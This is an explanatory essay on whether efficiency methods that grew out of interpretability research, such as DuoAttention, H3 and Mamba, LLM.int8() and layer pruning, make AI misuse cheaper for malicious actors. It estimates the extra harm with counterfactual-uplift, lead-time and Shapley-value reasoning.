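# Do Efficiency Gains from Interpretability Research Help Malicious Actors? How to Estimate the Difference They Make

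## How research into model internals could make misuse cheaper

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal parts and activity. Many interpretability researchers want to make AI safer by learning whether a model is deceiving its users, or why it gives a wrong answer, when its outputs alone do not settle the matter. Some of their findings also show which parts of a model matter for a task. Engineers can then use less memory and computation on the rest, which makes the model cheaper to run for everyone, including people who use AI for fraud, hacking or propaganda. Researchers disagree about how much such savings add to what those people could do anyway, and no study appears to have measured the effect from end to end.

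### What interpretability researchers do

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not specify what the model learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

An ordinary test of a model feeds it inputs and records the outputs. Interpretability researchers also record the activity of individual components while the model reads a sentence. Then they switch a component off, or overwrite its activity with activity from a different sentence, and see how the output changes. If the model loses one ability but keeps the others, the component probably contributes to that ability. If nothing changes, the model may not have needed the component for that task. An engineer trying to reduce hardware costs could use the second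 result as a hint about which components to remove.

Attention heads are the components that come up most often in this subject. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many attention heads, which work in parallel to fetch information from earlier text. For every token, a head computes three short lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The weight on token *j* is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), where *q* is the query, *k*ⱼ is the key of token *j*, and *d* is the length of the lists.

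In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran the model Llama-2-7B on the text "The best fruit is orange. What is the best fruit? Orange." When the model predicts the last word, one attention head puts its weight on the first "orange". Another puts nearly all its weight on the opening and most recent tokens, and little on the relevant words in between.

Heads of the first sort are rare. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, called them retrieval heads and found that they make up less than 5% of the heads in every model they tried. They hid a sentence in a long unrelated text (a tip that visitors to San Francisco should have a sandwich in Dolores Park) and asked the model for it. With the retrieval heads switched off, the model still wrote fluently but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. It still answered correctly when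 randomly chosen other heads were switched off instead. The other heads do other work, but most of them seem able to do it without access to the whole text, so giving them that access is wasteful.

### Three places to save memory

As a model writes a reply, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token. According to Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Memory Calculator*, the cache of Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, takes 144 KiB per token. At that rate, a text of 32,768 tokens needs 4.5 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte), and a short exchange of 2,000 tokens needs under 0.3 GiB. Xiao and colleagues calculate that a million tokens in Llama-3-8B would take 137 GB, more than an 80 GB graphics processor can hold.

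Pruning means removing parts of a model, or of its stored context, that contribute little to its output. If an attention head uses only the opening and most recent tokens, software can delete the keys and values for the tokens in between from that head's share of the cache. Xiao and colleagues did this and cut memory use for long texts by a factor of up to 2.55. Pruning can also be much cruder. The free program llama.cpp runs language models on ordinary computers, and the documentation for its conversion tool, *quantize*, shows how to delete layers 20, 21 and 22 of a model with a single option.

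The tool's main job is quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only sixteen, so a weight has to move to the nearest available level. If the levels lay 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.3127 would become 0.3. The model loses a little accuracy and shrinks a great deal:

**weight memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

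A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and 4 GB at 4 bits. Real files are somewhat larger because the formats keep some numbers at higher precision. llama.cpp lists Llama 3.1 8B at 32.1 GB in 32-bit form and 4.9 GB in a popular format that averages about 4.9 bits per weight.

Applying that formula doesn't require interpretability, but knowledge of a model's internals can help in deciding which layers tolerate heavy compression. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, describes several methods that estimate each layer's sensitivity, keep the sensitive layers at higher precision and compress the others more.

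### Training costs and inference costs

Training produces a model's parameters, and inference means running the trained model to produce output. Their costs differ enormously, and a finding that makes one cheaper may not reduce the cost of the other.

*Transformer Math 101* (Anthony, Biderman and Schoelkopf, 2023), a guide from the research group EleutherAI, gives the usual approximations. Training takes about 6 × *P* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A forward pass, which is all inference requires, takes about 2 × *P* operations per token. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 4.8 × 10²² operations, and a 1,000-token reply takes 1.6 × 10¹³, so the training run takes as much computation as three billion replies.

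Training a model also takes more memory than running it, though the difference is smaller. By the rules of thumb in EleutherAI's *FAQ*, a 10-billion-parameter model needs at least 20 GB to run at 16-bit precision and at least 160 GB to train, at 16 bytes per parameter.

Most malicious actors never pay to train a model from scratch, because they can use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They pay only for inference and sometimes for fine-tuning, a short further round of training that adapts the model to a purpose. Interpretability research could lower both costs. Zhang and colleagues describe fine-tuning methods that first locate the neurons relevant to a task and then update less than 1% of the model. For inference, they list methods that skip uninformative tokens, bypass whole layers or shrink the KV cache. A finding that makes training from scratch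 cheaper helps only the much smaller group with the money, data and staff to attempt it.

### From a finding to harm

For an interpretability finding to increase misuse through efficiency, a chain of events has to hold:

finding → method → usable software → adoption by a malicious actor → more harm

A finding about model internals saves nothing until someone builds a method that uses it. Wu and colleagues only suggested that future work on compressing the KV cache should take retrieval heads into account. Xiao and colleagues then worked out how to treat those heads differently from the rest without damaging the model, using two caches in each layer and a short training procedure that sorts the heads. Other findings have not got that far. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the set of active retrieval heads changes as the model writes, but leaves it to future work to build a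 cache that follows those changes.

The method then has to become software that people can use. Research code often supports only a handful of models and requires users who can fix it. Someone who runs models through a packaged program gets only the methods its maintainers have built in. But once a popular program includes a method by default, every user has it, including malicious ones, without needing to know where it came from.

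Whether an actor benefits from a more efficient program depends on how they access AI. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can install the program, while someone who uses a commercial chatbot benefits only if the provider lowers its prices or raises its usage limits.

The last link is the easiest to assume without checking. Suppose a fraudster runs Qwen3 8B at 16 bits to write scam messages, with about 2,000 tokens in the cache at a time. By Raschka's figures, the weights take 14.9 GiB and the cache less than 0.3 GiB, so a method that halves the cache frees less than 1% of the memory. The same method would free about 12% for an attacker who feeds the model 32,768 tokens of stolen source code. Even a large saving produces no extra harm if the actor is short of something else, such as bank accounts to receive the money or the skill to use what the model writes. An actor's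 binding constraint is the resource whose shortage limits the harm they can do, which may or may not be computing power.

Knowledge of a model's internals can also help people weaken its safeguards, as Barez and colleagues warn, but that risk is separate from efficiency gains.

### The dispute

The argument began when Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, whether such work might speed up AI progress more than it helps safety. Much of the debate over publishing since then has been about AI capabilities in general rather than misuse, so its arguments apply only partly to fraudsters and hackers.

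One argument for expecting little effect is that efficiency researchers would find the same methods anyway. Companies have strong commercial reasons to cut their computing bills, and many engineers look for ways to do so without studying how the model works. Hobbhahn and Chan observed that most past advances came from high-level insights combined with trial and error rather than a detailed understanding of networks. A commenter on their LessWrong post argued that so few people work on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing interpretability research clearly helps the field progress relative to capabilities. Work on attention heads provides some direct support for the idea that efficiency researchers would find these methods independently. *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and reward, to identify the heads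 that matter for reasoning, and compresses the cache of the others. However, it is not a clean example of independent discovery, because the paper discusses earlier methods built on retrieval heads.

Second, they argue that malicious actors already have most of what they need. Open-weight models and the tools that compress them are free to download. Someone who can already fit Llama 3.1 8B into 4.9 GB gains only a new method's improvement over those tools.

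The opposing side answers that computing power often limits misuse, so any saving matters. A group with one graphics processor can run only so large a model and so many copies of it. If the model needs less computing power, the group can run more copies or a better model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which every actor gets more performance for the same money. In its example, which concerns training, a large investor reaches a capability first, and later efficiency gains bring it within a smaller investor's budget. By then the large investor has moved well ahead, which may help defenders if that investor is on their side, but the smaller investor still has the capability.

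People on this side also doubt that interpretability contributes as little as the sceptics suppose. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, written for the group Convergence Analysis, Mckernon (2023) argues that the better people understand a model, the easier it is to improve, but concedes that commercial researchers would probably continue the work if safety-minded ones stopped. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts credits sustained study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements. However, Potts counts loose, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, while many engineers would call the same work ordinary debugging, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability.

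In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more efficient or capable, but that is no longer a safe summary of the field. Zhang and colleagues now devote a part of their survey to efficiency, and *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on interpretability work about redundant heads to avoid storing part of the cache. It is less clear whether such methods reach the most widely used models. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of no interpretability-inspired advance that had lasted in state-of-the-art systems, but added that a single one could have a very large effect.

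Malicious actors can already use free compression tools, but a further saving may still help those who use all of them and are short of memory. Even if a method from interpretability research relieves an actor's shortage of computing power, the research may not be to blame, because an efficiency team might have published the same method a few months later.

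## Defining the quantity to be estimated

The quantity to estimate is an interpretability finding's counterfactual uplift, meaning the harm malicious actors can do with the finding minus the harm they could have done without it. The baseline, the world without the finding, includes every open-weight model, compression tool and rival research team that would have existed anyway. If an efficiency team would have published the same method a few months later, the finding accounts only for the extra harm done in those months.

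### Marginal risk

Policy researchers already use this kind of difference to assess open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls it marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. In the paper's method, the analyst first specifies a threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst next works out how much harm the threat already causes and which defences (spam filters, software patches, laws) limit it, and then asks what open models add, whether defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

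Kapoor and colleagues applied this approach to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had free tools and defenders could use AI too. That judgement, from early 2024, assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can adapt an open image model to a particular person, and many such models run on a laptop or phone. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

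The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, used the same idea when it advised the President on open weights. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models.
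- It comes from future releases, over and above the weights that people can already download.

The last condition matters most for research findings because a published method, like published weights, cannot be recalled. NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. The evidence has improved slowly since then. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

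### Assessing a finding instead of a model

An attacker can run a model on the day of its release, but someone has to turn a finding into software before an attacker can use it. A finding is also easier to duplicate. If Meta had never released Llama 2, no other company could have released those exact weights, whereas any team that studies the same model can discover the same fact about it. Publishing a finding therefore mostly changes *when* people get a method, so the estimate must include a measure of time.

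Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, analyse publication in these terms. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves, learning it from each other or reading another team's paper. They also ask whether attackers can understand and apply it. The actors who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to discover it.

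The zone depends on what researchers publish. Actors need a lot of skill to use a bare insight, and much less to use working code. By this reasoning, Wu and colleagues' discovery of retrieval heads would have directly helped very few attackers. The caching method that Xiao and colleagues built on such differences between heads would have directly helped somewhat more.

Shevlane and Dafoe also count what defenders gain. Cheaper inference helps both a company scanning its own code for flaws and an intruder scanning the same code. Counterfactual uplift measures only what attackers gain, so a positive figure does not by itself show that publication was a mistake.

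### Misuse that grows with use

Some misuse grows with the amount of computation an actor can afford. A fraudster who can generate twice as many messages for the same money may reach more victims. A simple model of the added harm is:

**added harm = *a* × *b* × *h* × (*g*ᵉ − 1) × *p* × *L***

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | Share of the actors who adopt the method |
| *b* | Share of their misuse for which computing power is the binding constraint |
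| *h* | Harm per year from this kind of misuse in the baseline |
| *g* | Factor by which the method cuts the cost of computing (2 if it halves the cost) |
| *e* | Responsiveness of harm to cheaper computing |
| *p* | Probability that the method depended on interpretability |
| *L* | Lead time in years |

The product *a* × *b* × *h* is the yearly harm that a saving could affect. Actors differ greatly in how much harm they do, so *a* should weight each actor by that harm. If one gang in ten adopts the method but that gang causes half the harm, *a* is 0.5. The value of *b* should describe only the adopters. People who are short of computing power have more reason to adopt a money-saving method, so *b* is probably higher among adopters than among malicious actors in general.

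The term *g*ᵉ − 1 is the proportional increase in harm. Suppose a method halves the cost of computing, so *g* is 2. If *e* is 1, harm doubles, a 100% increase. If *e* is 0.5, harm rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. If *e* is 0, harm stays the same. Defences can lower *e*, as a spam filter does when it catches most of the extra messages.

It is easy to overstate *g*, which has to measure the saving on the actor's whole cost compared with the tools the actor already uses. For the fraudster who runs Qwen3 8B on short texts, a method that halves the KV cache has a *g* of only about 1.01, if the fraudster pays by the amount of memory used.

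A single number for *e* is crude, because harm may respond strongly to the first saving and weakly to the next. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a more detailed approach for AI assistants. The developer estimates how long it takes to cause a given harm, with and without the assistant, and how much time potential attackers are willing to spend. Together, these estimates give the risk with and without the assistant, and the uplift is the difference. Someone who knew what attackers would pay for computing could replace *e* with a curve estimated in a similar way.

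The extra harm lasts for *L* years because after that the same method is available in both histories. Slow adoption doesn't change this if it is equally slow in both. If attackers take a year to pick up a new method, the extra harm starts and ends a year later.

Analysts should estimate the lead time *L* on the assumption that the method did depend on interpretability, because *p* already covers the possibility that it didn't. Shortening *L* to allow for that possibility and then multiplying by *p* counts the same doubt twice and makes the answer too small.

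### Capabilities that matter once an actor reaches them

Other misuse grows in jumps. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* distinguishes a model's performance, such as its accuracy at predicting text, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world. Performance improves continuously, but a capability may appear abruptly. If the best model an attacker can afford cannot find a certain kind of software flaw, running it 10% more often doesn't help. The attacker needs a better model, so what matters is when they can afford one.

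Suppose a good enough model costs *C* to run today, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* every year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*r*ᵗ. An actor with a budget of *B* can afford it once *C*/*r*ᵗ = *B*, which happens after ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln *r* years. A method that divides the cost by *g* replaces *C* with *C*/*g*, so the date moves forward by:

**ln *g* ÷ ln *r* years**

The faster costs fall anyway, the less a given saving matters. One example of *r* comes from the same paper, which reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. At that rate, a method that halves the cost brings the date forward by about six months. The rate for running language models may be quite different.

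The date moves only if the new, earlier date falls within the lead time, because after that the actor would have had the method anyway. In the table below, the method moves dates six months earlier and the lead time is twelve months.

| Month the actor would reach the capability if the method never appeared | With the finding | Without the finding | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 months |
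| 15 | 9 | 12 | 3 months |
| 24 | 18 | 18 | None |

The actor in the middle row gains only three months because another team publishes the method in month 12, and the capability immediately becomes affordable. The analyst estimates the resulting harm by multiplying the time gained by *p* and by the harm the actor would do per year with the capability. Defenders also lose that time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that society's protection depends on the time between a large developer discovering a dangerous capability and malicious actors obtaining it.

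### Choices that change the answer

A researcher deciding whether to start a project should compare a world where the finding exists with one where nobody made it. A researcher deciding whether to publish a result they already have should compare publishing it with leaving it unpublished. The second difference is usually smaller, because an AI company that keeps a method secret may still use it to lower its prices, and malicious customers would then benefit even without publication.

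Both baselines move as the field advances, because each new finding is added to the tools against which the next is compared. If twenty findings each cut the cost of inference by 5%, each looks negligible, but together they cut it by 64%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this danger for AI models as a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small marginal risks accumulate until the total is unacceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* proposes that developers disclose whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Efficiency research needs a similar disclosure. A current baseline is right for a decision about one finding, but measuring how much a series of findings has added requires a baseline fixed at an earlier date.

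The answer also depends on the actor. For lone criminals who use packaged software, *a* stays near zero until the package includes the method. A gang with a competent programmer may be able to adapt research code that it could not have invented, which puts it in the Goldilocks zone. A state may have researchers who would find the method themselves, and enough processors that a saving hardly matters, so both *L* and *b* are likely to be smaller. It makes sense to estimate each group separately and add the results. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable attackers, because a publication that is useless to a state may still help many weaker groups.

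The last choice is whether to assess one paper or a whole field. For one paper, the lead time runs until another team publishes the same thing, which may take only weeks. For interpretability as a field, it runs until people who do no interpretability research would have arrived at the method, which could take years. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a researcher should disregard that another group will soon publish the same work and ask what the whole field should decide. They also recommend judging a line of research by the methods likely to grow out of it, since an early paper can look harmless because of weaknesses that later work fixes.

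### When several teams would find the same method

Suppose ten interpretability teams would each find the same method within the same month, and nobody else would find it for three years. If any one team had not existed, the method would have appeared at most a month later. Each team therefore made almost no difference individually, although the ten together brought the method forward by three years.

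Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) uses the example of two men who shoot someone at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. He had previously argued that such cases require an appeal to what the group does together. In this draft he withdrew that argument, reasoning that only individuals make decisions, so each person should weigh the expected effects of their own act. He added that each person should hold back if doing so has no downside and there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. Withholding an interpretability finding rarely meets the first of these conditions, because it can deprive safety researchers of something useful.

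A team's expected effect also depends on how likely the other teams are to succeed. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes three teams that each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Adding the three teams' counterfactual effects gives 37.5%, which is less than half of the 87.5% chance that at least one team succeeds.

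The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the whole amount among the contributors instead. If the teams join one at a time, a team's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order of joining. The first vaccine team to join raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, the second by 25 and the third by 12.5, so each team's Shapley value is about 29.2 points, and the three values add up to 87.5. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) applies the idea to a harmful release, in which ten people each copy the language model GPT-2 and make it freely available. One release is enough to cause all the damage, so each person's counterfactual effect is zero, but each person's Shapley value is one tenth of the damage.

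For the ten interpretability teams, the possible figures are:

| What the analyst measures | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing one team | 1 month at most |
| Effect of removing all ten teams | 36 months |
| One team's Shapley share of the 36 months | About 3.6 months |

An analyst should never multiply a counterfactual effect by a Shapley share, because this adjusts for the other teams twice. The lead time is only one month because the other nine teams exist, so dividing it by ten to share it among all ten teams adjusts for those nine again. An analyst calculating a Shapley share has to start from the 36 months instead.

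Shapley shares are useful for dividing responsibility after the fact, but they can mislead a team deciding what to do. A commenter on the vaccine post supposed that success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. The expected net value is 2 with either one or two attempts, but only 1 with three. Each of the three teams still has a positive Shapley value of one third. A third team that joined for that reason would make the outcome worse. It would have stayed out if it had based its decision on its counterfactual effect, a loss of 1.

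That reasoning treats the other teams' plans as fixed. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects that when every developer reasons this way, "everyone else is doing it" becomes a standing excuse for risks that they should be coordinating to avoid. The objection is strongest against people who can influence what others do. One of the ten teams, acting alone, controls about a month of lead time, but a funder or conference that sets publication rules for all ten controls three years and should use that figure.

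## Tracing an efficiency gain back to interpretability

In the formula for added harm, *p* is the probability that a method depended on interpretability. Analysts can't observe whether the method would have been invented without the interpretability finding, so they have to estimate *p* from papers and experiments. They can check who studied the model's internals and why, whom the method's inventors credit, and whether the method still works without the part that the finding suggested.

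Motive matters because an engineer who studies a model to compress it would do so even if no interpretability researchers existed. Credit is weaker evidence, because researchers sometimes cite work that merely resembles their own and sometimes fail to mention work that influenced them. The most informative evidence is an experiment that compares the method with a version that doesn't use the finding, but few papers include one.

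### Induction heads and the H3 layer

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic discovered induction heads while trying to reverse-engineer small transformers, work that they hoped would make AI safer. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If a story mentions "Harry Potter" and the model later reads "Harry" again, the head makes "Potter" more likely. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, this takes two heads in different layers:

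1. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each token, so "Potter" now carries a record that "Harry" came before it.
2. When the model reads the second "Harry", the induction head puts its weight on the token whose record matches, which is "Potter", and raises the probability of that word.

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They studied 34 transformers and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds some causal evidence. Two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, did no better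 than chance on an artificial sequence task when their induction heads were switched off, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

The connection with efficiency came nine months after Olsson and colleagues' paper. Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it with each token, so they need no KV cache and the computation per token stays constant. However, in 2022 they still predicted text noticeably worse than transformers.

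In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause with two small tests of the skills that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In the induction test, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In the associative recall test, it reads a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and has to answer "2". Attention scored 100% on both. Two existing state space designs scored 36% and 7% on the induction test, where guessing would score 5%.

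Fu and colleagues then designed a layer called H3 that could pass. It handles the list of pairs as follows:

1. One state space component delays each key by one step. When the model reads "2", the layer therefore still has the preceding "a" available.
2. The layer multiplies the delayed key by the current value. In the part of the layer that deals with "a", the product is zero unless the token comes straight after an "a", so only "2" gets through.
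3. A second state space component stores the "2" for the rest of the text.
4. At the final "a", the layer multiplies its memory by the current query, which releases the "2".

The delay does much the same job as the earlier of the two heads that Olsson and colleagues described. H3 scored 100% on the induction test and 99.8% on associative recall. Fu and colleagues write that research on the mechanistic basis of language models informed the design and the choice of tests. They also credit linear attention, an approximation of ordinary attention that takes less computation. They took the associative recall test from a 2016 paper that predates the discovery of induction heads.

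One comparison in their experiments helps to measure dependence. They trained models of about 125 million parameters, some with H3 layers and some with Gated State Spaces, the older design that had scored 7%. In some versions they kept two ordinary attention layers. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A transformer of the same size scored 20.6.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
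|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

H3 lowered perplexity by 3 points in models without attention but by only 0.2 in models with two attention layers, probably because those layers could do the recall that the older design could not. The finding therefore mattered much more for pure state space models than for the hybrids with attention that companies went on to build.

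A hybrid with H3 generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer because its state space layers need no cache. This was already true of older designs, so the speed did not come from the finding either. Studying induction heads helped narrow the gap in quality, which made the existing speed advantage more useful.

### From H3 to the hybrid models now in use

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3 into a design called Hyena. They chose test tasks based on interpretability research, and Hyena matched a 335-million-parameter transformer with 20% less training computation. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes them as writing that their work "would not have been possible without" research on the mechanisms of transformers, among other things. This is strong credit, but Hyena was not the design that came into wide use.

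Gu and Dao (2023) introduced Mamba. Dao had also worked on H3 and Hyena. Earlier state space models update their memory by the same rule for every token, so they cannot keep or discard a token based on its content. Mamba computes the rule from the current token, a mechanism Gu and Dao call selection, so it can leave its memory almost unchanged when a token is irrelevant.

Gu and Dao motivate selection with the induction test and with selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered among irrelevant ones. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the induction test on sequences of a million tokens.

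Mamba's basic block is a simplified version of H3's, so the line of descent is real, but the evidence that Mamba *needed* induction heads is much weaker. H3 scored 57% on selective copying. Replacing its core with Mamba's selective layer raised the score to 99.7%, and the selective layer reached 97% even without the multiplications that H3 wraps around its core. Researchers had introduced the selective copying test under another name by 2019. Gu and Dao also prove that selection in its simplest form is the gate found in older recurrent networks:

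**new memory = (1 − *g*) × old memory + *g* × current input**

The network computes *g*, a number between 0 and 1, from the current input. Engineers had used gates like this since the 1990s, so someone with no interest in interpretability could have arrived at selection by building on them.

In *Jamba* (2024), Lieber, Lenz and colleagues describe an open-weight model with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Its KV cache takes 4 GB for a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32 GB for Mixtral, a transformer of similar size. They name H3 among their closest predecessors but note that it performed worse than pure Mamba. They chose the one-to-seven ratio by training smaller models with different designs and comparing the results. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) concludes that the proportions of the different layers appear to matter most for a hybrid's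 quality. Induction heads may help explain why a few attention layers make such a difference, but engineers could try different proportions without that explanation.

The connection is more distant for Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. Its main component is a layer called Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a table linking keys to values. For each new token, the layer fades the table a little, looks up the value stored under the token's key, and writes back part of the difference between that value and the correct one. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it as a finer-grained version of an earlier layer, Gated DeltaNet, which fades the whole table at a single rate. Gated DeltaNet was an attempt to improve Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, by adding the delta rule, an error-correction method from 1960. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2 layers directly,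 alongside a few attention layers. Any influence of induction heads on these models had to pass through H3, Mamba and Mamba-2, and the designers added ideas from elsewhere at every step.

### Retrieval heads and DuoAttention

The path from retrieval heads to DuoAttention is much shorter. Wu and colleagues described the heads in 2024, and Xiao and colleagues published their compression method later the same year. Two researchers, Guangxuan Xiao and Yao Fu, worked on both papers. However, Xiao and colleagues did not pick out the heads by inspecting what each one attends to. They used training:

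1. They gave each head an adjustable number, α, between 0 and 1. (Where several heads share a cache, the group gets one α.)
2. They replaced the head's output with a mixture: α × (output with access to the whole text) + (1 − α) × (output with access only to the opening and most recent tokens).
3. They froze the rest of the model and adjusted the αs on long artificial texts containing facts to recall. The training kept the model's output close to the original, while a penalty pushed every α towards zero.
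4. They kept the full cache for the heads whose α stayed high, and a short cache for the others.

This procedure would work just as well for an engineer who had never seen an attention map. But Xiao and colleagues had a reason to expect that only a few heads would need the whole text, and they trained on recall because that is what retrieval heads do.

*Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* reports that DuoAttention works well on an ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B but degrades badly on a version trained to reason at length, and attributes this to DuoAttention's focus on retrieval heads. It also describes a later method, PruLong, that sorts heads by how well the model predicts ordinary long documents. PruLong shows that the sorting can work without a recall test, but like DuoAttention, it keeps the full cache for some heads and compresses the rest. DuoAttention therefore probably depended on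 the discovery that heads differ in this way, and much less on the techniques Wu and colleagues used to make it.

### Outlier activations and 8-bit models

Quantization researchers themselves discovered that a few of the activations in large language models (the numbers that pass between layers) are far larger than the others. These outliers make the usual way of storing numbers in 8 bits less accurate. That method places 255 evenly spaced levels between the largest value and its negative, then rounds each number to the nearest level, which works well if the numbers are of similar size. Suppose a list contains 0.3, −0.5, 0.8 and 60. The levels have to reach 60, so they lie about 0.47 apart, and 0.3 becomes 0.47. Without the outlier, they would lie about 0.006 apart and 0.3 would become 0.302.

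LLM.int8(), which Tim Dettmers and colleagues released in 2022, deals with the outliers separately:

1. It finds the few columns of activations that contain a value above a threshold.
2. It multiplies those columns by the matching weights at 16-bit precision.
3. It does the rest of the multiplication, more than 99.9% of the values, in 8 bits.
4. It adds the two results together.

Dettmers's free library, bitsandbytes, includes the method, and so does Hugging Face's Transformers, one of the most popular packages for running open-weight models.

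The method probably could not have been designed without studying model internals, because its designers had to know where the outliers were. In a standard interpretability experiment, they set the outlier features to zero, and the model's perplexity rose by several hundred per cent. Removing the same number of random features made almost no difference. But Dettmers and colleagues were efficiency researchers who wanted large models to fit on fewer processors. They did the analysis themselves because 8-bit models kept losing accuracy as they grew, and they would have had that reason even if the field of interpretability had not existed.

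### Similar layers and layer removal

A transformer layer doesn't replace its input. It adds something to it and passes the sum to the next layer. Men and colleagues reasoned that a layer which adds very little must be close to redundant. Zhang and colleagues describe their score, called Block Influence, which compares each layer's input with its output:

**influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between input and output**

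Men and colleagues score each layer's influence as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, then delete the layers with the lowest scores. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the input is (3, 4) and the layer adds (0.1, −0.1), the output is (3.1, 3.9), the similarity is 0.9996 and the influence is 0.0004. If the layer adds (4, −3) instead, the output is (7, 1) and the influence is 0.29.

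Men and colleagues were looking for layers to prune, so their motive was efficiency, as it was for Dettmers and colleagues. Their method also has an obvious substitute. An engineer with a 32-layer model could delete each layer in turn, measure the damage, remove the least useful one and repeat. Removing eight layers this way takes 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 tests, none of which requires training. The similarity score saves most of that work, but the engineer could reach a similar result without it.

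### Broad and narrow definitions

Whether LLM.int8() and layer removal count as achievements of interpretability depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues begin their survey with a strict definition, in which mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a network into understandable components and causal mechanisms, but they include far more in practice. The first technique they describe, magnitude analysis, gives each component a score based on the size of its numbers and selects the components with the highest scores. They cite Dettmers and colleagues as an example and classify Men and colleagues' score the same way.

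Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that magnitude is only a rough guide, since a later layer may cancel a large activation, but most of the methods in their section on more efficient inference rely on it. They attribute only one example there, retrieval heads, to circuit discovery, which traces how components work together to produce a behaviour. If methods that rely on magnitude count as interpretability, then so does much of compression research, including the old practice of deleting a network's smallest weights.

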